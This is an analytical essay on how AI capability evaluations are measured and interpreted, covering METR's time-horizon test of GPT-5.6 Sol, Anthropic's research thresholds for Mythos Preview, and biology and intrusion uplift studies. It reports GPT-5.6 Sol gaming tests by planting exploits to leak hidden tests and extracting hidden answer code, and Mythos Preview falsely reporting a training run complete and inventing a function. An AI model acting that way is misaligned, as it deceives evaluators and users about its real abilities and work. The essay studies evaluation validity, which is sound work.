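In June 2026, METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR found that the result depended mostly on how it counted cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

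| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None published |

The same attempts can give very different results depending on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model tries a 12-hour task ten times, succeeding honestly twice, failing honestly twice and cheating its way to a pass six times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester leaves those attempts out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The estimated horizon would then be below 12 hours, about 12 hours or above 12 hours, respectively.

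Each way of counting cheating attempts assumes something about how the model would have done without cheating. Counting them as failures assumes it would have failed every time, which is probably too harsh on a model that cheats because cheating is quicker. Counting them as successes assumes it would have passed every time, which is probably too generous. Leaving them out assumes they were otherwise like the honest attempts, which would overstate the model's ability if it mostly cheats when it is stuck.

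Excluding the cheating also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the confidence interval is so wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, so METR has little data at these lengths anyway. For these reasons, neither the 71-hour nor the 270-hour figure is a credible measurement. The 11.3-hour figure is more plausible, but it could still be too high if METR missed some of the cheating.

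METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based these conclusions on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This reasoning is sound but weaker than a direct measurement, because a model can depart from the trend and the other scores came from the developer. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

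Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour estimate is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Comparing those models' standard results with the figure of more than 270 hours would suggest an enormous leap, most of it due to the change in counting.

Fixing the loophole and running the task again is better than any of these three methods. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions also affect how often models cheat, so testers could also clearly forbid the exploit. If the model then succeeds without the exploit, it already had the skill. If it fails repeatedly after a serious effort, its earlier passes probably came from the exploit.

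### When an exploit reveals a dangerous skill

An exploit can make a score worthless as a measure of one skill but still be good evidence of another. When GPT-5.6 Sol passed a task by extracting hidden source code, METR learned little about whether it could write the program the task asked for. But finding information that someone has tried to hide is part of breaking into computer systems, so a tester who discards the run as invalid may lose evidence about the model's ability to break into them.

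How much an exploit reveals about a model's capability depends on how hard it was. Opening an unprotected file called "answers" shows almost nothing. But if a model works out how a grader handles submissions, then builds one that makes the grader leak its hidden tests, it has shown that it can analyse an unfamiliar program and find a weakness in it. Testers could judge the difficulty by timing how long security specialists take to find the flaw in the same environment. They could also give older models the same opportunity, since a new exploit may only mean that the environment had a new flaw.

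Testers should record a serious exploit as a failure in the research test, or as missing data if they can rerun the task. They should also record it in the assessment of intrusion skills, as a success at whatever the model did. One exploit in a test environment is far from a successful attack on a defended network, but it is a good reason to test the model's intrusion skills directly.

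## Whether the skill extends beyond the test

A model can earn its 80 points on the bicycle test legitimately and still be little use in the workshop. The test only requires it to name a fault from a clear photograph, whereas talking a beginner through a rebuild involves an afternoon of questions, stripped bolts and parts that don't fit. Checking premise 3, that the skill extends to the real work, therefore means examining the test's construct validity, which is whether it measures what its makers say it does.

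The idea comes from psychology. Psychologists can't observe a personality trait directly, so they infer it from questionnaires and then have to show that the questionnaires measure it. AI testers have the same problem with "scientific reasoning" or "the ability to do AI research".

### Coverage, agreement and prediction

A test has good coverage, or content validity, if its tasks include all the important parts of the ability. The bicycle test leaves out ordering the right part and recovering from a mistake. Agreement means scores rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same ability, and less closely with those on tests of different abilities (convergent and discriminant validity). Prediction, or predictive validity, means scores forecast performance in the real work. The town could measure this by having several models coach beginners, then checking whether beginners coached by models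 with higher quiz scores rebuilt more bicycles.

A large number of tasks can make a test's coverage look wider than it is. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes in a version of the Firefox browser and had it try to turn them into working attacks. Almost every successful attempt used the same two bugs, whichever group the model started from. A high success rate therefore showed that the model could spot and exploit those two bugs, not 50 different flaws, so Anthropic built a second version of the test without them. Both versions also left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, which a real attacker would have to get past.

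Few test makers check any of this thoroughly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. Most of the benchmarks were not tests for dangerous abilities, but developers often rely partly on general benchmarks like these when they argue about whether a model is dangerous.

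The review gives an example of how a test with fair questions and correct answers can still mislead. A mathematics contest that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model's score on it is weak evidence of how well the model handles large numbers.

### What it means for a model to have a capability

Measuring a capability requires a definition of what counts as having it. Philosophers often say that a person can do something if they would succeed by trying. One version of this for AI models is that a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, including the prompt, tools and settings, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at that task.

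"Some set of conditions" means that one failure doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. A mechanic who misses a cracked frame in a dark garage can still find cracks. "Reliably" excludes luck, since a program that printed random letters would very occasionally print the right repair. Because the output must be an attempt, answers that are right by coincidence, such as those a model has memorised, don't count. A refusal doesn't count as a failure either, because the model hasn't attempted the task.

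Testers can change a question to check whether an output is a real attempt to answer it. A model diagnosing a bicycle fault from a photograph should change its answer if the photograph shows a bent gear hanger instead of a worn chain, but not if the frame is red instead of blue. A model that ignores the hanger or reacts to the paint is probably doing something other than diagnosing faults. Anthropic's rewritten chart questions used only the first kind of change, the kind that alters the correct answer.

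One weakness of the definition is that it allows any conditions, so a tester could pair a poor model with software that performs most of the task. The ability would then belong to the model and software together. As with the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, this matters more for comparing models than for estimating danger.

On this account, "the model can do AI research" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the research, the conditions and the success rate. A model may be able to speed up a given program but unable to judge which program is worth speeding up.

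### What agreement between tests can show

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Researchers study this pattern with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden quantities, or factors, that could account for it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applied this method to 4,395 models and 19 sets of problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language tasks. A single factor accounted for 72% of the variation the problem sets had in common.

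A model's number of parameters alone explained about 47% of the variation in this factor, and Kearns argues that the factor is largely a stand-in for size rather than a measure of general ability. Kearns proposes instead that size influences several separate capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. Under this alternative, three factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

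The argument is weaker than it looks, because a version that rescaled the scores but left out model size produced almost the same three factors, so they probably come mostly from the rescaling. The new method also predicted scores on left-out problem sets with a smaller average error than an earlier method, but the difference was not statistically significant. The number of capabilities inferred from the tests therefore depends heavily on the analysis.

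Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a similar ambiguity in tests meant to stand in for paid professional work. The data covered 96 model configurations with scores on 12 tests, four of them "economic" tests of this kind. Zhu checked in two ways whether the economic tests measured anything of their own:

- The structural check adjusted every score for the model's release date and looked for a separate factor behind the four economic tests. Under the rule that Zhu had fixed in advance, there was none.
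- The predictive check left out one economic test at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11 tests. A single average of those tests explained 77% of the variation, and a description with three factors explained 81%.

The improvement is small, and it reversed when Zhu used decision-tree methods, which fitted the data worse. The three factors also improved predictions of most of the academic tests, so they captured information that a single average leaves out, but not necessarily a distinct economic ability. Zhu concludes that anyone who claims a benchmark is valid should state which kind of check it passed.

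Both checks compare tests only with other tests. If every test in a set has a clear goal and a known answer, the scores could agree perfectly and still not show how the model does on tasks that have neither. To find that out, someone has to look at how the model performs in actual work.

### Mythos Preview's AI research scores

AI research is a good case for this because a developer can observe both the tests and the work. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research applies to a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress, roughly by fitting two years of it into one. The company used to rule this out with a set of automated research tasks, whose bars it expresses in hours of skilled human work. These are the main results, after Anthropic excluded runs in which it detected cheating:

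| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a piece of code | 190-fold | 399-fold | 300-fold (40 hours) |
| Speed up the training of a language model | 34-fold | 52-fold | 4-fold (4–8 hours) |
| Forecast a series of numbers (lower error is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | 5.3 (40 hours) |
| Train a controller for a four-legged robot | 20.96 | 30.87 | 12 (4 hours) |
| Write a compiler, which translates code for a computer to run | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% (40 hours) |

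Mythos Preview passed two of the three 40-hour thresholds but missed the one for the compiler task, so Anthropic's statement that the model exceeds top human thresholds on all these tasks is too strong. Some of the lower thresholds were uninformative well before this model. For example, Opus 4.5 had already reached 16.5-fold in language-model training, about four times the threshold.

All five tasks give the model a set goal and a score it can use to track its progress. Researchers also have to choose the question, decide what evidence would settle it, and notice when an approach has failed. The suite covers the engineering in AI research fairly well but hardly tests these other skills. Even a perfect result would show only that the model could do about a week of well-defined work, whereas the threshold concerns replacing a whole research staff.

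### Anthropic's judgment about its own researchers

In April 2026, after about six weeks of internal use, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, mainly because staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer reached this view by talking to employees and observing their research. Anthropic didn't use the test results for this decision, because they could no longer rule anything out.

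Anthropic also surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on its harness. Staff reported weaknesses including managing vague, week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities, research taste, and checking its own work. None of the five tasks in the table directly tests the first three.

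The company published examples of the failures. In one, a user asked for a tutorial on making programs run efficiently on a different kind of chip. The user found four factual errors over 38 turns, despite asking twice for fact-checking. One requested check turned up four more, including a function the model had invented. The model also reported that a training run was complete because it had mistaken the target for the progress so far. In another case, a user wanted to know whether Anthropic's interface would accept two user messages in a row. The model gave two confident but contradictory explanations and tested the interface only when the user asked. A single call showed that the second explanation was wrong.

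Staff nevertheless estimated that the model made them, on average, about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculates that this speeds up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It calculates that doubling the pace of progress this way would take a productivity gain about ten times larger, or roughly 40-fold. If the pace rises as a fixed power of researchers' output, a fourfold gain would then speed up progress by about 30% (4^0.19 ≈ 1.3). However, people often misjudge their own productivity, so the fourfold figure is uncertain.

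#### Whether the judgment is sound

Anthropic's staff judged whether the model meets the threshold, but Anthropic concedes that it is "inherently difficult to make [the judgment's] basis legible" because the model does so well on the kind of task that can serve as a formal test. A judgment can be correct even if nobody can fully explain its basis. A head mechanic who has worked beside an apprentice for six weeks may know that the apprentice can't run the shop, whatever the exam results. Anthropic's staff likewise saw the model do the work that the threshold is about, so their judgment doesn't depend on a test as a proxy for that work.

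Outside testers saw similar weaknesses on the unpublished problem where Mythos Preview found four of the five key insights. They reported that the model judged the quality of its ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. The problem was well-defined and easy to verify, which should have suited the model, but the testers gave it very little time, and it might have done better with more.

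The published evidence is still thin. Anthropic found its examples by searching internal reports of problems, so the examples show that such failures happen, but not how often or whether people make fewer of them. If the 18 respondents were a random sample of staff, the share of all staff who thought the model could replace an entry-level colleague could be as high as 27%. Anthropic suspected the numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with respondents, as they had with the previous model, but it did not hold those discussions.

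Anthropic acknowledges that it mostly checked positive claims. When staff said the model had made a major research contribution, Anthropic followed up and found a real but smaller contribution, or one of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had designed. Checking negative reports as closely might have revealed contributions that people had overlooked. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because crossing a threshold brings stricter requirements.

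The conclusion was probably right for Mythos Preview. A model that can't replace an entry-level researcher is a long way from replacing the entire staff. Such a model could still greatly speed up research through a few narrow skills, though Anthropic considers this unlikely. But an informal judgment is a poor way to detect when a later model crosses the threshold, because nobody outside Anthropic can tell what would change it. Anthropic could make the judgment easier to check by choosing real projects at random, recording how far the model gets before someone has to correct it, and repeating this with each new model.

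### Research that the original authors graded

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the parts of research that Anthropic's suite leaves out. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model was built for. The agents had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors and web access. The researchers who wrote the two submissions then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

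The authors rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. Engineering was not the problem, since the agents repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and only one software bug needed a human to fix it. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The agents mostly failed at choosing what to do. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both began with their most ambitious ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and gave them up too soon. They could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which did not recommend acceptance in any of fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the research. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

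The AI reviews raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but listed the serious ones among numerous minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. A benchmark that counted the flaws a reviewer found would not have measured this weakness.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the agents because the original authors had spent months on their questions, but more time might not have helped the agents much, since they did not use all they had. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. NeurIPS reviewing is also inconsistent: when organisers had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. A narrow rejection would be weak evidence, but these scores were close to the bottom of the scale. Kirgis and colleagues released most of the material from one of the two projects, so other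 experts can check that verdict.

Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate. An agent that succeeded on 78% of projects would still fail twice in a row about 5% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05). If there had been 20 failures in 20 projects, the same calculation would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 14%. The study is stronger evidence about why agents fail, because an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions. The study does not directly test Anthropic's judgment of Mythos Preview, since the agents ran on other models. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

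### Whether broad success makes up for the gap

Defenders of test scores can reply that a model rarely reaches expert level on only one test. In Zhu's data, every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. A model that does well in programming, mathematics and professional tasks is more likely to do well at a new task than a model with one high score, which might reflect specialised training or an easy test.

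Using a wider range of tests helps, but it cannot correct an error that all the tests share. Suppose each score equals the model's real ability at research, plus an error peculiar to that test, plus an error common to every test, such as the advantage of having a clear goal. If both errors have a variance of 1, the average of *k* tests has an error variance of 1 + 1/*k*. That is 2 for one test and about 1.08 for twelve, and more tests cannot bring it below 1. Twelve quizzes therefore provide less evidence than a quiz, a programming task and an unpublished design problem, because those three are less likely to share a flaw.

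The gap between tests and real work also varies by field. A test such as ExploitBench resembles real intrusion quite closely, because the software flaws are real and an attack visibly works or doesn't. In research, it may take months to find out whether an idea was worth pursuing. An expert-level score is therefore much better evidence of the ability to write attacks than of the ability to do research.

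Even a wide gap can close quickly when only one skill is missing. If a project needs both sound engineering and good judgment, an agent that gets the engineering right 95% of the time and the judgment right 10% of the time completes about 10% of its projects. Getting the judgment right 50% of the time would raise its completion rate to about 48%. The same gain in judgment would raise the completion rate of an older agent, which got the engineering right only 10% of the time, from 1% to 5%.

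Developers might achieve such a gain by training agents on the verdicts of AI reviewers, if the reviewers can tell good research from bad. Kirgis and colleagues could not establish that they can, because both agents' papers were poor and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about them. Giving the same reviewers the original authors' papers would be an easy way to test this.

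Anthropic's experience suggests slower progress. Several of its employees had worked full-time for months on problems such as wrong answers to direct questions and strange choices in research, and the company didn't expect better prompting or more persistent feedback to solve them in general. Its research suite is unlikely to show when these problems are solved, because the model already scored above most of the thresholds while still making these mistakes.

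## Whether the skill removes an obstacle to serious harm

Premise 4 is that lack of the tested skill is what now prevents severe harm. A model may be able to talk any beginner in the town through rebuilding a bicycle, yet no more bicycles will be rebuilt if the beginners have no workshop. Whether the premise holds depends heavily on the field. Someone with excellent advice about a pathogen still has to obtain materials, do the laboratory work, produce enough of the agent and release it, but someone whose model has broken into a company's network has already done much of the harmful act.

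### What uplift measures

Researchers test premise 4 by measuring *uplift*, which is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with other available means. Attempting a task once affects how well someone does it the second time, so researchers usually split people randomly into two groups, give only one group a model, and compare the results. If 10% of beginners finish a rebuild with repair videos and 15% finish with videos and a model, the uplift is five percentage points, or a factor of 1.5.

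How much a model can help attackers depends on how often they already succeed without it. Perfect help with a stage of a plan that attackers already get through 80% of the time can raise their overall chance of success by at most a quarter (1/0.8 = 1.25). Perfect help with a stage they get through 2% of the time could raise it fifty-fold. A model could get the same expert-level score on tests of both stages.

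The result also depends on what the comparison group may use, which in most trials is the internet. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that instead compared the company's new model with Kimi K3, a rival model that anyone can download. This is a reasonable way to estimate what one more release adds. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with a researcher at the policy institute, reports that downloadable models are nearly as capable as the leading commercial ones, and that their safeguards were cheap and easy to remove.

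However, comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large cumulative improvement. If each of five releases raised a novice's chance of success by 20% over the one before, no single increase would look alarming, but together they would multiply that chance by about 2.5 (1.2⁵). Developers should therefore also report how much each model helps novices compared with having only the internet.

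### The Active Site trial

The best evidence about laboratory work comes from a trial by Active Site, a non-profit research group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that stand in for making a virus, in this case a harmless one, from its genetic sequence.

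Seventy-seven participants had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 had the internet with language models blocked. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

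The main outcome was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only four people with models did so, compared with five without. Almost everyone had expected more successes and a clear advantage for the people with models.

| | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, as the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
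| All three core tasks, as experts and forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| All three core tasks, actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells only, actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the change only about 36% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models more than doubling a novice's chance of success or making it much worse.

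Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), and they put the probability that models help at all at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

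Other measures also suggest a modest benefit. People with models were further ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they grew cells about six days earlier on average. But those who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that a large effect was unlikely, and the data don't support a much stronger conclusion.

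The trial's control group also bears on premise 4, because five novices in it completed the core tasks in eight weeks without any model. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that Luca Righetti, a senior author, thinks nobody should dismiss the fact that novices succeeded at all. Lack of expertise was a serious obstacle for most participants, but some overcame it once they had a laboratory, materials and time.

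### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The low success rate among people with models may be because laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, which people gain by practice and can't easily put into words. If so, better text will not help much. Or the models may have given bad advice, in which case better models might help.

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis that supports the second explanation for part of the work. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a fourth colleague read participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and way to join them before doing anything by hand. This choice required only reasoning about sequences, so a good model should have been able to make it.

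In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people with models had requested the right materials, but only 12 completed the task. This made hands-on work look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested the right pieces of DNA along with others, and then used the wrong ones. At most 29 people began their final attempt with a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on step could therefore be 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

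If good advice had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and they had succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This rough estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose a workable plan may also have been more careful at the bench. If none of the others could have done the hands-on work, good advice would not have changed the total.

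The reanalysis may also overstate the share of failures that came from bad planning, because Rodriguez and colleagues classified people by their last attempt. Someone who started with the right pieces, spoiled the experiment through a handling mistake and then switched to the wrong pieces would count as having an unworkable plan. Wrong advice explains many of the failures on this task, but 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, so a lack of hands-on skill was also an obstacle.

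In the original paper, people with models did worse at only one of the 22 steps, the final completion of the DNA task, which fits the reanalysis well. The models seem to have helped people start sooner and get further, but then often to have given them wrong answers on the most important decision. Joe Torres, the trial's other senior author, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

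#### Newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle badly worded questions much better than the older models did. A new trial could therefore find more uplift, and the 2025 result is a poor guide to what current models can do for a novice. This doesn't show that uplift has already grown, because a novice with correct advice still has to complete the experiment. Active Site planned a follow-up trial for late 2026.

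Current models still have weaknesses that matter in a laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to LAB-Bench, tested whether AI agents could use the records of real experiments to decide what to do next. The researchers' company, Gamow Labs, graded each answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The two best agents, running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria.

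A sensible plan that differed from the laboratory's would lose marks, so 41% may understate the agents' judgement. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the knowledge they needed. An experienced biologist could supply such a hint, but a novice probably could not.

#### What no trial has tested

Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. Participants did each task separately and never had to combine them into one project. Hindustan Times reported that, as of May 2026, no published experiment had tested whether AI helps people make real pathogens or keep up production long enough to make a weapon. An experiment covering the whole process would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons.

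Novices may also be the wrong people to study. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed people from Cold War weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that someone who needs a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

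Anthropic likewise worried less about novices using Mythos 5 than about "well-resourced threat actors", whom it thought the model could "significantly uplift" without safeguards. It judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. The Active Site result offers little reassurance about well-resourced actors, because they may already have the laboratory and trained staff that novices lack.

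In a post on the lessons of the trial, METR (2026) writes that studies of expert teams will be considerably harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success at something new is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

### Written tests with a person involved

The gap between a model's score and the help a person gets from it appears even in tasks that require no laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study led by the AI data company Scale AI and SecureBio. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest.

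Ten novices from fields such as English and philosophy took the written tests, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they averaged 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. The experts averaged 22.2%, less than the novices with models. But o3, one of the models the novices could use, had scored 43.8% on its own, so they would have done better by submitting its answers.

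Models working alone also did better than novices using them on many of the other problem sets. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, and those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. A developer who assumes that users will perform as well as the model does alone may therefore overestimate them. This gap may shrink as people get used to following the models' advice, even if the models stay the same.

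In the study's main result, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, which is roughly 3.5 times as high. The 4.16-fold improvement in accuracy given in the study's summary is actually a ratio of odds. Models made no clear difference on one set of problems, perhaps because participants had received the key scientific paper in advance, which left the models less to add.

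Both this study and the Active Site trial used models from about the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Access to these models raised novices' scores on the virology test more than fivefold, but made success at a typical laboratory task only about 1.4 times as likely. The participants and tasks differed, so the two figures measure the gap only roughly. Still, someone who used the test scores to predict laboratory performance could be badly wrong.

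#### Plans written with Mythos Preview

Writing a complete laboratory plan is closer to the harmful work than answering a quiz, though it still involves no experiments. Anthropic ran a trial with Mythos Preview in which people wrote plans for difficult virology procedures. According to Hindustan Times, the participants had PhD-level expertise, and those with models worked much faster and wrote better plans than those with only the internet.

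Graders counted critical failures, meaning errors that would stop a plan from working. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, gives an average of 4.3 per plan with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a page on a personal wiki, gives 11.6 for people with only the internet. If the wiki's figure is right, access to Mythos Preview cut critical failures by well over half.

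However, every plan contained at least one critical failure. If such errors occurred independently at an average of 4.3 per plan, only about 1.4% of plans would contain none (e^−4.3 ≈ 0.014). The average would have to fall to about 0.7 before half the plans were free of them. The share of error-free plans could therefore stay low for several model releases and then rise quickly. This calculation slightly understates the risk, because a skilled person could find and correct some of the errors in the laboratory.

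In a second trial, biology experts used Mythos Preview to draw up plans for a catastrophe. No plan was both likely to succeed and much improved by the model. One evaluator told Anthropic that some of the model's suggestions would guarantee failure. Both trials suggest that the model gave experts real help, but not that it removed the obstacle.

### The dispute over biological tests

Researchers disagree about how strongly tests like these indicate danger. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the studies available at the time and concluded that they did not support the popular concern about AI and biorisk. They objected that the *threat models*, the accounts of how a model would lead to harm, mostly covered only access to information. An attacker would also need materials, specialised skills and laboratory facilities, so they wanted researchers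 to study every step from obtaining information to causing harm.

They also found the studies weak. One reported that models could help students plan an attack, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. Two larger studies with such a group found no statistically significant uplift. A company reported "minor uplift" but left out most of the details.

The reviewers' second criticism is much weaker now. The models in those studies were from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, and the Active Site and Scale AI studies have proper comparison groups. Their first criticism still applies, because no study covers the whole chain. A 2026 RAND interview makes the same point, describing information from a model as one small step on a long path to an attack.

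A small step can matter if it is the one that stops most people. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that the few people who want to carry out a biological attack rarely have the expertise and resources. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials, or roughly one person in 270,000. If motive and ability are unrelated, that rarity is a very strong protection, and a model that made the ability merely uncommon would greatly weaken it. By August 2026, RAND (2026) held that AI was lowering the technical, operational and motivational barriers to biological attacks.

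Writing for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined eight developers' tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They found that the tests barely covered two obstacles: physical skill, which people learn by doing, and access to a well-equipped laboratory. They doubted that either obstacle settles the matter, because virologists do not treat physical skill as clearly more important than the other obstacles, and quite a lot of people already have access to laboratories.

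Ho and Berg also found some of the tests impossible to interpret. In one of Anthropic's trials, a model would have reached the company's threshold for concern if people using it scored five times as high as people with only the internet. The internet-only group scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, which makes sense only if scores could exceed 100%. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was right to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, since nobody could rule the danger out.

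#### Tests as one tier of evidence

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends tests of models by ranking them against other kinds of evidence. They are stronger than theoretical arguments but weaker than uplift studies in real laboratories. The strongest evidence would be an actual attack or near-miss, but nobody wants to wait for one. Developers can also rerun the tests cheaply on every new model.

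Speed is a better reason than cost for using tests. METR's post puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for building the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. But the trial took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while participants were in the laboratory. A developer can't wait for such a study before each release. METR's post proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests.

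SecureBio has a similar idea, which it calls "correlates of uplift". Researchers would record why participants failed in a laboratory trial and then find or write test questions that detect the same weakness in a model. If improvement on those questions predicted improvement in the laboratory, the questions could replace the trial. The reanalysis of the Active Site transcripts is a start, because it identified a specific mistake that a test could check for. But researchers would need several large trials with different models to establish the correlation, and SecureBio counted only one study that was large enough.

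SecureBio also defends tests as a way to rule out danger, but they can do this only while models fail them. Once models pass, a developer must either get evidence about the obstacles Ho and Berg describe or act without it.

An uplift trial may overstate how much AI would help an attacker if the trial supplies a laboratory that the attacker would have to build. It may understate that help if participants have only eight weeks and are less determined than someone planning an attack. SecureBio warns that people may read a null result as "no risk" when the trial's design could not have detected the risk.

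### Computer intrusion

Tests of computer intrusion leave out much less of the harmful work. A model that writes a working attack on real software has done something an attacker needs, and a novice doesn't need manual skill to carry out the rest. The attack requires computers and network access, which almost every attacker has.

AISI's expert-level security tasks, on which GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview each succeeded about 70% of the time, test skills one at a time. The institute's simulated network attack is closer to real crime because the model has to complete all 32 steps of it. A model that does so has shown that it can plan, recover from mistakes and use what it learned in one step to carry out the next, abilities that separate tasks might not test.

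However, the simulation has no active defenders to watch the network for unusual behaviour, lock accounts or disconnect machines. Active defence could make a large difference over 32 steps. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing the intruder at each step, the intruder would get through all 32 unnoticed about 19% of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). With a 10% chance at each step, that would fall to about 3%.

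Even 19% could be enough for an attacker with many targets. If the model could complete the technical work half the time, it would take over about one closely monitored network in ten. Someone who ran it against 100 companies could expect around ten successes, provided the defenders did not warn one another.

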